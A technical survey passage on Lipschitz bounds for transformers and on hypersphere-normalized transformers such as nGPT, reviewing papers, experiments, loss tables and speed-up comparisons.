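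The sum appears because one change to a token alters its query, key and value together. The factor ⅓ compensates for the sum when all norms are 1. The table shows the calculation for a model with one attention block and one MLP block, so α = ½.

| Quantity | All weight norms 1 | All weight norms 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of embedded tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Size of queries, keys and values | 1 | 2 |
| max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) | 1 | 4 |
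| B for the attention block | 1 | ⅓ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 16 |
| Network bound after attention | 1 | ½ + ½ × 16 = 8.5 |
| B for the MLP block | 1 | 4 |
| Network bound after the MLP | 1 | 8.5 × 2.5 = 21.25 |

Doubling the weights raises the bound from 1 to about 21. With norms of 1, the bound stays at 1 at any depth. With norms of 2, the bound grows faster in later blocks because the tokens have grown. After the MLP block, the tokens' RMS norm can reach 2.65, so the queries, keys and values of a second attention block could reach 5.3. The third row of the table would then be 28 instead of 4. Language models trained this way have reached bounds above 10¹⁰⁰.

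LipsFormer's residual connections scale each block's output by α but leave the input unscaled. With M blocks of bound κ and α = 1/M, the network's bound is (1 + κ/M)^M, which is below e^κ. Taking a weighted average of the input and the block's output instead reduces this limit to e^(κ−1), so blocks with bound 1 give a network bound of 1 rather than up to 2.72. Neither formula is useful in practice when κ is in the thousands.

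### Longer sequences

Transformers with normalization also limit the inputs to attention, because the normalized tokens have a size that depends only on learned scale factors. The attention block then has a finite bound even though the normalization before it does not. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied how this bound depends on the number of tokens n. If no token is longer than R, and a is the spectral norm of W_KᵀW_Q/√d, standard attention has the Euclidean bound

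√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(a²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

For long sequences, this grows in proportion to √n. Such growth can occur because all tokens may attend to the same one. If that token's value moves by 1, each of the n outputs moves by 1, and the whole output moves by √n. A bound based only on the largest change in any token, like the one from Newhouse and colleagues, avoids this factor.

Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on the number of tokens n, ‖W_V‖(1 + 3aR²)e^(2aR²). It is smaller than the n-dependent bound above 58 tokens if aR² = 1, but only above about 10¹⁷ tokens if aR² = 10. Dividing attention by this bound would guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1, but would make the block nearly useless on short sequences. Varying sequence length is less of a problem for images, because a vision transformer usually cuts every image into the same number of patches.

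Castin and colleagues passed extracts of real text, up to 100 tokens long, through BERT and GPT-2 and measured the steepest slope of individual attention layers at each input. In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the sequence length n. It grew as √n on inputs built to be difficult, though for the untrained GPT-2 this required tokens about four times as large as those from real text. In the trained GPT-2, the slope could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text, apparently because token sizes varied with sequence length.

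Other local bounds depend more closely on the particular input. One from *SpecFormer* (2024) grows as n² and with the square of the input's size. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) includes a term that depends on how each token spreads its attention. The spread matters because softmax has slope ½ when two tokens share the attention equally, but a slope close to 0 when one token receives nearly all of it. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the new bound was tighter than all earlier ones in every head and layer of a large vision transformer with 196 tokens, although it grows faster with n than Castin and colleagues' bound. Local bounds hold only near the given input, so a certificate needs the largest value over the whole region it covers.

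### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, proved that a constrained transformer can in principle approximate a broad class of functions. Their MLP layer is the convex potential layer used in certified classifiers. Their attention layer updates a query x using context tokens y₁, …, yₙ:

x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ A yⱼ, where Pⱼ is proportional to exp(x·Ayⱼ).

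Because the same matrix A determines the scores and the values, the sum is the gradient of a convex function of x. The slope of that gradient is the variance that made ordinary attention unbounded, and it is at most S², where S is the length of the longest vector Ay. If η is at most 2/S², the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x, by the same argument as for the convex potential layer. However, this limit on η makes the step small. With A = 1 and context tokens at 100 and −100, η can be at most 0.0002, and the layer moves x by at most 0.02.

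The theorem covers functions with a single output on a bounded domain. They must be 1-Lipschitz in the query for a fixed context and have some Lipschitz bound C in the context, using the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of tokens. Furuya and colleagues show that their transformers can approximate every such function, regardless of the number of tokens. In ordinary self-attention, each token is both a query and part of the context, so changing a token also changes the context. The bound C then applies as well, and the constant of 1 does not carry over to the whole map. The networks in the theorem also have input and output maps without norm limits of their own. The theorem includes only the combinations that meet the overall limits and does not provide a way to enforce those limits in training.

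Furuya and colleagues also cite an anonymous 2026 paper that builds a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer from a similar convex function. The layer uses a proximal map, which finds the new point by solving a minimization problem instead of taking one gradient step. This map is 1-Lipschitz for any step size but generally takes more computation.

### Certified vision transformers

Certificates for image classifiers need bounds that are both valid and small, and few transformers with attention have come close to achieving both. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) found layer normalization unusable, warned that removing it can seriously reduce accuracy, and called the available bounds for attention and MLP blocks loose. *CertViT* (2023) converted pretrained vision transformers to distance-based attention and argues that simply forcing a transformer to a low Lipschitz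 constant leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low.

*LipShiFT* (2025) removes attention altogether. It builds on ShiftViT, a vision transformer that, like LipNeXt, moves information between positions by shifts. These shifts have no parameters and are 1-Lipschitz. According to its conclusion, LipShiFT's certified scores come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Withstanding these attacks doesn't prove that a model is robust to others, so any guarantee has to come from the Lipschitz bound.

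Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Shifts move information the same way for every image, whereas attention combines it according to the image's content. No one has shown how much that flexibility would raise or lower certified accuracy in a network with a tight bound.

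## Language models trained with an enforced bound

Norm limits may help a transformer even if nobody certifies its predictions, because they can keep training stable without layer normalization. Newhouse and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training transformers whose weight matrices were kept within a norm limit after every step, to learn how well such models predict text and how small their Lipschitz bounds can be. They began with networks small enough to train hundreds of times and ended with a 145-million-parameter language model, slightly larger than GPT-2 small. All the weight norms in these experiments are RMS-to-RMS norms, and the distance between two transformer inputs is the largest RMS change in any token's vector.

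### Muon and AdamW with the same constraints

In the first experiment, Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 MLPs with three weight matrices each on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers with two million parameters each on the works of Shakespeare. They paired AdamW and Muon with the constraint methods described earlier and varied the learning rate and the strength of each constraint. They then grouped the runs by Lipschitz bound and kept the run with the lowest validation loss (the error on held-out data) from each group.

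With weight decay and with spectral normalization, Muon reached lower losses at lower bounds than AdamW on both tasks. AdamW was competitive only with the spectral hammer, which does not guarantee a limit. Keeping the best runs slightly favours Muon because it had more attempts on CIFAR-10, with 928 runs to AdamW's 682. The CIFAR-10 runs also shared one random seed, so small differences between methods may be noise.

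Spectral normalization, the soft cap and the hard cap, when used with Muon, came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, with lower Lipschitz bounds. The other methods tested with it, including projection to equal singular values, came within 4%. The hammer let the norm of the hidden matrix exceed its target for most of training. The most accurate networks, however, had loose limits. Spectral normalization and the soft cap did best with a sigma-max of 6, which allows a bound of 6³ = 216 for three matrices.

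### Two classifiers under attack

A smaller Lipschitz bound should make a classifier harder to fool. To test this, Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 MLPs with about 45% test accuracy. One, trained with Muon and a soft cap at sigma-max 3, had a bound of 15.2. The other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The researchers attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, using changes of increasing Euclidean length.

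The accuracy of the network with the lower Lipschitz bound fell more slowly, and fooling it took larger changes. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined gradually, while the other network's dropped abruptly.

These bounds compare RMS norms, and they are much smaller in Euclidean norms. An image has 3,072 values and the network produces ten scores, so a bound of K becomes K·√(10/3,072), which is 0.87 for the first network and 435 for the second. A margin of 0.2 would therefore certify a radius of 0.16 for the first network, while the second would need a margin of about 100 for the same radius. Newhouse and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, so a stronger attack could lower their results. The two networks differ in both optimizer and constraint, so the test cannot separate their effects.

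### Shakespeare with a bound below 2

The Shakespeare transformers predict the next character in a text. Each has three attention blocks and three MLP blocks, a width of 256 and no layer normalization. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60% of the characters correctly. The best model in the sweep had a loss of 1.20 and a bound of about 6. These losses correspond to perplexities of 3.6 and 3.3, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely characters.

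Newhouse and colleagues cite a loss of 1.47 for a published model by Andrej Karpathy, which is wider than theirs, has six layers and trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW, while theirs trained for 2,000 with Muon. They acknowledge that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned and that the optimizer could explain their model's lower loss. Their own sweep is better evidence, because the lowest loss on both Shakespeare and CIFAR-10 came from a model with an enforced norm limit. At this size, then, the constraint did not have to reduce accuracy.

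This model has a bound below 2, although it required a sigma-max of about 2. If all its matrices had a norm of 2, the rules for attention and MLP blocks would give a bound of about 1,200. A bound of 2 corresponds to norms of about 1.2 throughout. Most of the matrices therefore presumably stayed well below their limit, and the small bound came from their norms after training rather than from the limit itself. This is plausible because the last matrix of each block started at zero and the learning rate was halved with each residual layer going back toward the input. Newhouse and colleagues needed this learning-rate scaling to reach the reported losses and do not know why.

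### Scaling up to 145 million parameters

The larger models build on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-style model on web text to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. The record from February 2025 used 0.7 billion tokens and took three minutes on eight H100 processors. This baseline is heavily tuned, which makes the comparison much harder than the one on Shakespeare.

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer norm, QK norm and a function that limits the final scores. They replaced squared ReLU with rescaled GeLU, averaged the residual connections and divided attention's dot products by d. After every training step, they limited the embedded tokens to an RMS norm of 1 and applied a constraint method to all the other weight matrices. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest single activation in the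 network on a test batch.

| Model | Sigma-max | Tokens (billions) | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Perplexity | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | – | 0.7 | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 27 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | – | 0.7 | none | 37.4% | 3.491 | 33 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer design | – | 0.7 | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 62 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 156 | 14 |
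| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 35 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 45 | 71 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 36 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 27 | 160 |
| Same design, no constraint | – | 0.7 | none | diverged | diverged | – | – |

The model with a bound of 10 trained stably but predicts text badly, with a perplexity of 156 compared with 27 for the speedrun baseline. The model with sigma-max 16 matched the baseline after training on four times as many tokens. It still used less than a third of the 8.9 billion tokens that Karpathy's original GPT-2 reproduction took to reach the same loss.

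A model may not need a bound of 10²⁶⁴ to reach this accuracy. The run at sigma-max 16 had twice the limit of the runs at 8, but it also used four times as much training data. A model with sigma-max 8 might also have matched the baseline if trained on 2.8 billion tokens. The table also has no model between sigma-max 1 and 8, a range in which the bound climbs from 10 to more than 10¹⁰⁰.

The clearest evidence that a constraint helps comes from the run without one. With layer norm and the other stabilizers removed, training diverged unless the weights were limited. The limit does not have to be small, since 16 was low enough to prevent divergence. These runs don't show whether the limit has to come from a spectral method, because none of them used the same design with ordinary weight decay, which also caps norms under Muon.

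Newhouse and colleagues rebuilt the LipsFormer design of Qi and colleagues as a language model, with cosine attention, CenterNorm and learned residual factors. They trained it with Muon to make the comparison fairer, since AdamW gave an accuracy of only 22.7%. It was still less accurate than all three models with sigma-max 8. An appendix gives its loss as 3.61 instead of 4.130, but the higher figure fits its accuracy better, since models with losses near 3.6 predicted about 36% of tokens correctly. Like the original LipsFormer, which was an image classifier, this version skipped each residual connection in half of all training steps. Such strong regularization may have hurt a model trained on only 0.7 billion tokens.

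The bound of 10¹³⁰ for this model is too low for sequences longer than 128 tokens, because LipsFormer's attention bound grows with the square of the number of tokens. At 1,024 tokens, each of the twelve attention blocks would contribute about 64 times as much, which adds 22 to the exponent.

### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

A rough calculation gives a number of about this size. The model has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks, so each residual connection computes 23/24 of its input plus 1/24 of the block's output. The calculation assumes that every weight matrix has a norm of exactly 16.

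The calculation first bounds the size of the tokens, because attention's Lipschitz bound depends on it. An attention block can multiply a token's size by up to 16²/3, or about 85, and an MLP block by up to 16²/1.1289, or about 227. Averaging each block's output with its input reduces these factors to 4.5 and 10.4. One pair of blocks can then enlarge the tokens up to 47-fold, and eleven pairs can enlarge them by a factor of up to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ before they reach the last attention block.

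If x is the largest RMS norm of the incoming tokens, then queries, keys and values have norms of up to 16x, and an attention block has the bound

⅓ · 16 · (16 + 16 + 16) · (16x)² = 65,536x².

Averaging divides this by 24. The first attention block, where x = 1, multiplies the network's bound by about 2,700, or 10^3.4. From each attention block to the next, x grows by a factor of 47 and x² by about 2,200, so the exponent rises by 3.3 and reaches 40.2 at the twelfth. The twelve exponents add up to 262. The MLP blocks contribute a factor of 11.6 each, or 10^12.8 in total, which brings the network's bound to about 10^275.

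The table below gives the same count for other limits. Only the first row includes a final multiplication of all scores by 8.

| Sigma-max | Bound by this count | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 10⁷ | – |
| 4 | 10⁵⁰ | – |
| 8 | 10¹³⁷ | 10¹⁰⁵ to 10¹³⁴ |
| 16 | 10²⁷⁵ | 10²⁶⁴ |

The three models with sigma-max 8 have different reported bounds, so Newhouse and colleagues evidently calculated the bounds from each model's final norms, not from the limit. The bound for spectral normalization is closest to the count. The bounds for the two caps are far below it, as expected if their norms drift below the limit late in training. At sigma-max 16, norms averaging about 5% below the limit would explain the difference between 10²⁷⁵ and 10²⁶⁴.

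Most of the exponent in the Lipschitz bound comes from the growth of the tokens. If they stayed at an RMS norm of 1 throughout, the bound for sigma-max 16 would be 10⁵⁴, due to the product of the weight norms. The other 221 orders of magnitude arise because each attention block squares the worst-case growth of all the blocks before it.

### The proven worst case and the observed activations

On a batch of 393,000 tokens of real text, the largest activation entry in the model with bound 10²⁶⁴ was 160. A vector's RMS norm cannot exceed its largest entry, so the token vectors had RMS norms of at most 160, far below the 10²⁰ they could reach by the end of the network in the worst case of the count.

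If the tokens entering every attention block had an RMS norm of at most 160, the observed size, the bound at such inputs would be about 10¹⁰⁷. This is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁶⁸ but still useless as a guarantee. It also covers only inputs that keep the tokens this small, and a test batch cannot show that all inputs do. Small activations also don't prove that the model is insensitive, because a function can have small outputs and steep slopes, as sin(1000x) does.

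Newhouse and colleagues compare their model's largest activation entry, 160, with 148,480 in the speedrun baseline. The norm limits may not account for all of this difference. The baseline uses squared ReLU, which turns an entry of 385 into about 148,000, whereas the constrained models use rescaled GeLU, which never enlarges an entry. The largest entry in the Modula baseline, which also has no weight constraint, was 1,464. Training the speedrun baseline's architecture with GeLU would show how much the change in activation function contributed.

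Small activations could also help with low-precision arithmetic. The 8-bit number format commonly used for activations has a maximum of 448, so an activation of 160 fits without rescaling, but one of 148,480 does not. The constrained models already ran the matrix multiplications in their attention and MLP layers in 8-bit arithmetic. Newhouse and colleagues leave to future work whether smaller activations make low precision more accurate.

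### How strictly the bound was enforced

The models with the lowest and highest bounds, 10 and 10²⁶⁴, both used spectral normalization with two rounds of power iteration at each step. Power iteration underestimates norms, so the weight norms ended up about 10% above the sigma-max limit. The limit was therefore not a hard constraint, and a bound computed from sigma-max alone would be too low.

For the small model, raising all norms in the blocks from 1 to 1.1 increases the count from 8 to 10.1. This is close to the reported bound of 10, which may therefore already include the excess. For the large model, the same 10% excess, from 16 to 17.6, would raise the count from 10²⁷⁵ to 10²⁹⁶, a factor of more than 10²¹, but both bounds are too large to guarantee anything useful.

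Newhouse and colleagues used a stricter soft cap here because their matrix sign can overshoot 1 by up to 14.5%. They calculated the cap's strength for updates 20% larger than the learning rate, which leaves a further 5% for rounding errors.

The formula for MLP blocks mistakenly divides by 1.1289 a second time, but this has little effect. At sigma-max 16, the error lowers the bound by a factor of 3.8, which is negligible next to 10²⁶⁴. At sigma-max 1, it lowers the bound by 6%, or by 7% if the norms are 1.1. With norms of 1.1, the bound is 9.5 with the error and 10.1 without it. The abstract's claim that the bound is below 10 could therefore be slightly wrong, but the model's sensitivity is of the stated order.

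Rounding also affects the guarantee. In 8-bit arithmetic the computed output changes in small jumps, and a function with jumps has no Lipschitz bound. Strictly speaking, the bound applies only to the function the network would compute in exact arithmetic.

To check the bounds, readers can download the two attacked classifiers and the most accurate Shakespeare transformer from the data page, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025). The page doesn't include any of the 145-million-parameter models, but retraining one takes five to ten minutes on eight H100 processors.

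### The prospects for a tighter bound

Tighter constants for softmax will not lower the exponent much. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the constant of ½ holds in every p-norm. The largest slopes measured on attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3 were 0.4999 and 0.4995, so the constant can hardly be lowered further. Even if using it halved the bound of every attention block, the bound for the whole network would fall by a factor of only 4,096.

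The proof for the language models above measures softmax's sensitivity differently. It bounds the total change in the attention weights by the largest change in any score, using a constant of 1. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) calculates the exact constant at each input. If the tokens are split into two groups and p is the share of attention that goes to the first, the constant is the largest value of 4p(1 − p) over all possible splits. It equals 1 if some split divides the attention evenly, and 0.36 if a single token receives 90%.

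Emadi then measured ordinary transformers with 774 million parameters early in training. The largest attention weight in each row rose on average from 0.01 to 0.17, so attention became far more concentrated. Yet in every sampled layer the constant stayed near 1 for at least half of the rows, because the weights in such a row can still be split into two groups with nearly equal sums. The value of 1 in the proof is therefore nearly exact for typical tokens. Even if the constant were 0.36 in all twelve attention blocks, the exponent of 275 would fall by only about 5.

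Restoring layer normalization would stop the tokens from growing, but its slope can be as high as 316. Emadi's bound for a transformer with ordinary residual connections multiplies each block's constant by that slope and adds 1 for the residual connection. With 24 blocks of constant 1, the network's bound would be 317²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰.

Holding every norm at 1 keeps the bound from growing. Hu and colleagues showed that this can work in a large model, using a two-billion-parameter image classifier without attention. The language model with sigma-max 1 also had a small bound, but its accuracy was only slightly more than half the baseline's. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that a different architecture, or something better than a single bound for all inputs, could help. They found no principled way to choose the weight limit, the scale of the attention scores or the scale of the final scores,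 so they used sweeps to set all three.

Brau and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification. The runs with 145 million parameters support this conclusion, because a limit of 16 successfully replaced layer normalization but implied a bound that was useless as a certificate. Brau and colleagues consider it an open question whether trainability requires the Lipschitz property.

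## Transformers with weights and activations on the unit sphere

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization and instead limited the norms of whole weight matrices. Other researchers normalize almost everything, fixing the length of weight vectors and activation vectors at 1, to speed up training rather than to obtain a Lipschitz bound.

This approach builds on weight normalization, which Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, proposed as a way to separate a vector's length from its direction. It writes the weight vector w of each neuron as

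w = g · v/‖v‖,

where the number g is the length and v determines only the direction. The optimizer adjusts g and v separately. Salimans and Kingma reported that this speeds up gradient descent and gives much of the benefit of batch normalization, an earlier method that rescales activations using averages over a batch of training examples. Unlike batch normalization, it does not make the output for one example depend on the others.

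The gradient for v is g/‖v‖ times the part of the gradient for w that is perpendicular to v. With v = (3, 4), g = 2 and a gradient for w of (1, 0), this gives (0.256, −0.192). As with spectral normalization, steps perpendicular to the weights never shorten them, and v grows throughout training under plain gradient descent, as *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (2020) notes. A perpendicular step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7° but a vector of length 5 by only 1.1°. The effective learning rate therefore falls as v grows, without anyone choosing how fast. Resetting the length to 1 after every step prevents this.

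### How nGPT works

*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this reset to a whole transformer. After each training step, it rescales the vectors that make up every weight matrix to length 1. These vectors have as many entries as the hidden state, the vector that represents a token as it passes through the network. They are the rows of the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the inner entries of the MLP, so each entry of the result is the cosine of the angle between a row and the hidden state. They are the columns of the matrices that turn a block's result back into a hidden state. The vectors in the input and output embeddings, one per vocabulary token, also have length 1.

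The network normalizes activations too. It rescales a block's output to a unit vector b, moves the hidden state h part of the way toward b, and rescales the result:

h ← Norm(h + α(b − h)), where Norm(x) = x/‖x‖.

Here α is a list of learned step sizes, one for each entry of h, all starting at 0.05. After training, they averaged 0.25 for attention blocks and 0.37 for MLP blocks in a 24-layer model, and 0.20 and 0.32 in a 36-layer model.

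For example, suppose h = (1, 0) and the block's output is (0, 3), which is normalized to b = (0, 1). With a step size of 0.2 for both entries, h moves to (0.8, 0.2). Rescaling this vector, which has length 0.825, gives (0.970, 0.243), so h has turned by 14°. A block output of (0, 30) would have the same effect. An ordinary residual connection would give (1, 3) for the first output and (1, 30) for the second, and later blocks would need larger outputs to turn the longer vector by the same angle.

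Moving a fifth of the way along the arc from h to b would turn h by 18° instead of 14°. Loshchilov and colleagues tested this, but it lowered the loss by only 0.08% and made each training step 10% slower, so they kept moving h along the straight line. They compare the final rescaling to a retraction because it returns the hidden state to the sphere.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for some parts of the network. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and all scores in this range, softmax cannot give any token a probability above 0.023%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's score by a learned factor. These factors averaged 61 in one trained model. At 61, a token whose cosine is 0.2 higher than every other token's gets a probability of about 86%.

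Attention needs a similar correction. The dot product of two random unit vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d in size, so nGPT multiplies attention scores by √d, whereas a standard transformer divides them by √d. Learned factors also rescale the queries, the keys and the inner entries of the MLP. Without rescaling, the inputs to the MLP's activation function would be so small that the function would be almost linear. Most of these factors need not be learned, since fixing those for queries, keys and MLP entries at 1 and using one shared factor for all token scores raised the loss by only 0.4%.

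The design drops weight decay, warmup, and layer norm and its variants, but it performs six normalization operations per layer instead of two.

### The first results

Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At both sizes, nGPT reached the same loss as a standard transformer with about 4 times fewer training tokens at a context length of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. With a 4,000-token context, the larger nGPT needed 20,000 steps to reach a loss that the standard model reached after 200,000 steps (about 400 billion tokens).

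Each step took 80% longer at a context length of 4,000 and 60% longer at 8,000, partly because the new normalization code was not yet optimized. The speed-ups in computing time were therefore about 5.6-fold and 12.5-fold. Omitting the normalization of queries and keys cut the time per step by 12% and raised the loss by only 0.12%, but the models then performed worse on texts longer than those used in training.

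The researchers tuned only the initial learning rate for both designs. The standard model kept a weight decay of 0.1 and 2,000 warmup steps throughout, and unlike nGPT, it did not normalize its queries and keys. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, so a run of 400 billion tokens repeats the text more than 40 times. The largest speed-ups may partly reflect how well the two designs train on repeated data.

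Token ratios can also make a modest improvement in loss look large, because loss falls slowly with more training. In later experiments on a range of nGPT models, loss fell roughly as the amount of computation to the power −0.054. At that rate, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more computation, and lowering it by 3% takes about 76% more.

### A replication with a stronger baseline

An independent test found a much smaller gain. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) tuned both nGPT and a standard transformer, training models with half a billion parameters on up to 70 billion tokens from a dataset large enough to avoid repetition. The standard model needed 1.8 times as many tokens as nGPT without QK norm, but only 1.29 times as many with it. Each nGPT step took 9.6% longer than a step of the model with QK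 norm, so the gain in computing time was about 18%.

A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the difference from the original results, because Franke and colleagues reproduced the short-run losses reported with the published nGPT code. In the same check, adding QK norm to the standard model lowered its loss by 2.6%, so the missing QK norm accounts for part of the original advantage. Franke and colleagues suggest that differences in data, training length, settings and code explain the rest. Their context was also shorter than that of the longest original runs. They ran each configuration once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

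They also proposed a cheaper design, anGPT. It allows weight vectors to be shorter than 1 and replaces some of the normalization with fixed multipliers. This works because two unrelated vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the length after a step is predictable. With a step size α, it is close to √(1 − 2α + 2α²), which for α = 0.2 is the 0.825 of the example above. Multiplying by 1.21 restores length 1 without measuring the vector. (The paper gives the multiplier as 1 − 2α + 2α², but by its own derivation it should be 1 divided by the square root of that number.)

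anGPT needed 1.4 times fewer tokens than the standard model with QK norm, and its steps took less than 3% longer. In a separate test, replacing nGPT's fixed lengths with an upper limit improved its loss slightly. Weight vectors therefore don't seem to need a length of exactly 1, although those in anGPT stayed close to it anyway. The loss of anGPT fell with computation at nearly the same rate as that of the standard design, so there was no clear sign that its advantage grows with scale.

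### Learning rates at larger sizes

Engineers usually tune the learning rate on small models and reuse it for large ones. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found that this does not work directly for nGPT. In their own implementation, the best learning rate stayed about the same when they added layers but changed when they widened the model or trained it for longer.

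The width matters because an Adam update with learning rate η changes an n × n matrix's output for a unit input by about η√n if the update and the input are unrelated, and by up to ηn if they are fully aligned. Keeping this change constant would require η to fall as n^(−1/2) in the first case and as 1/n in the second. Shigida and colleagues measured partial alignment, strongest early in training, and scaled η as n^(−3/4). They also found that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of tokens. With these and a few smaller changes, one learning rate worked for all their models, up to about 3 billion parameters, with no loss of quality. They did not report a comparison with a standard transformer, so their work doesn't test nGPT's speed-up.

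### The 2026 recipe

In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) tested the design on models closer to current practice. These hybrid models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with all earlier ones. They also use mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs. The largest model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3.23 billion are active per token.

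The recipe keeps the unit-length vectors and learned step sizes and adds several changes to the optimizer:

- The learning rate drops quickly at first and then slowly, reaching about a fifth of its peak halfway through the decay.
- No weight vector outside the embeddings may turn by more than 1° in a single step.
- The gradient passed back from the token scores no longer grows with the average of their learned factors. In an 8-billion-parameter nGPT, this average had kept rising during training and had acted as a hidden change in the learning rate.
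- A variant of Adam called GatedAdam makes larger updates to weights whose gradients are tiny.

GatedAdam changes how updates depend on ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. If √s is the typical size of a weight's gradient, Adam in effect multiplies the normalized update by √s/(√s + ε). In the 30-billion-parameter model, the median √s was about 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the usual ε, so Adam would have shrunk such a weight's update to 9% of its full size. GatedAdam replaces √s and ε in this fraction with their square roots, which raises the figure to 24%. Although ε is meant to prevent division by zero, it also affects training here, as it did in the reinforcement learning experiments of Gogianu and colleagues.

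Training also uses some warmup again. During the first tenth of training, the angle limit rises from 0° to 1° and some learning rates increase.

The table gives validation losses for four of the six sizes.

| Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Standard model | nGPT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.21 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 | 3.4% |
| 4 billion | 0.61 billion | 215 billion | 1.433 | 1.393 | 2.8% |
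| 14 billion | 1.74 billion | 560 billion | 1.283 | 1.249 | 2.6% |
| 30 billion | 3.23 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.211 | 1.175 | 3.0% |

At the largest size, nGPT matched the standard model's loss with about half as many tokens and had an overhead of about 6%. The gain did not shrink steadily with model size, which is encouraging because others had tested the method only on smaller models. The training data contained about 500 billion distinct tokens, so the largest models saw most of the text at least twice.

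The learning rates also fit the rules that Shigida and colleagues derived from a different architecture. From the 7-billion-parameter model to the largest one, the width grew 1.6-fold and the number of tokens 3.2-fold. For these increases, the rules would lower the learning rate to 48% of the 7-billion-parameter model's value, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg lowered it to 43%.

The standard model and nGPT differed in much besides normalization. The standard model used AdamW with settings recommended by its developers, and its learning rate stayed constant for much of the run before falling. nGPT used a different optimizer and schedule, and its learning rate was adjusted for several of the model sizes. Loshchilov and Ginsburg say the result does not isolate the effect of any one part, and they left a full set of ablations for later.

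In tests on nGPT models with up to 7 billion parameters, GatedAdam needed 15–20% fewer tokens than Adam's usual rule. If the saving is the same at 30 billion, nGPT with the usual rule would need about 60% of the standard model's tokens. Neither design was trained with Muon, so these runs don't show whether nGPT would keep its lead over a standard model with that optimizer.

The next table puts the measured speed-ups side by side. The last column divides the saving in tokens by the extra time per step.

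| Experiment | Context length | Fewer tokens by | Extra time per step | Net speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loshchilov and colleagues | 1,000 | 4× | – | – |
| Loshchilov and colleagues | 4,000 | 10× | 80% | 5.6× |
| Loshchilov and colleagues | 8,000 | 20× | 60% | 12.5× |
| Franke and colleagues, without QK norm | 2,000 | 1.8× | – | – |
| Franke and colleagues, with QK norm | 2,000 | 1.29× | 9.6% | 1.2× |
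| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 8,000 | about 2× | about 6% | 1.9× |

With larger data sets and stronger baselines, the saving in tokens fell to a factor of two or less. Halving the tokens needed to train a 30-billion-parameter model is still a large saving, but this figure comes from the method's developers and has not been independently tested at that scale.

### Unit spheres in reinforcement learning

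*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that control simulated bodies. Its network design, SimbaV2, keeps weight vectors and internal features at unit length so that neither can grow as the training data shift. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on 57 control tasks and further gains from larger networks. SimbaV2 also predicts a distribution of future rewards and rescales the rewards, so its overall scores do not measure the effect of normalization alone. Fixed weight lengths also regulate the size of updates, and the results of Gogianu and colleagues suggest that this could explain any benefit from normalization without a Lipschitz bound.

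### Why unit vectors do not give a small bound

Unit-length rows limit a matrix's spectral norm only loosely. The norm is largest when all the rows are identical, reaching 32 for 1,024 rows and 64 for 4,096 rows. Random unit rows give much smaller norms, about 2 for a square matrix and about 3 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns.

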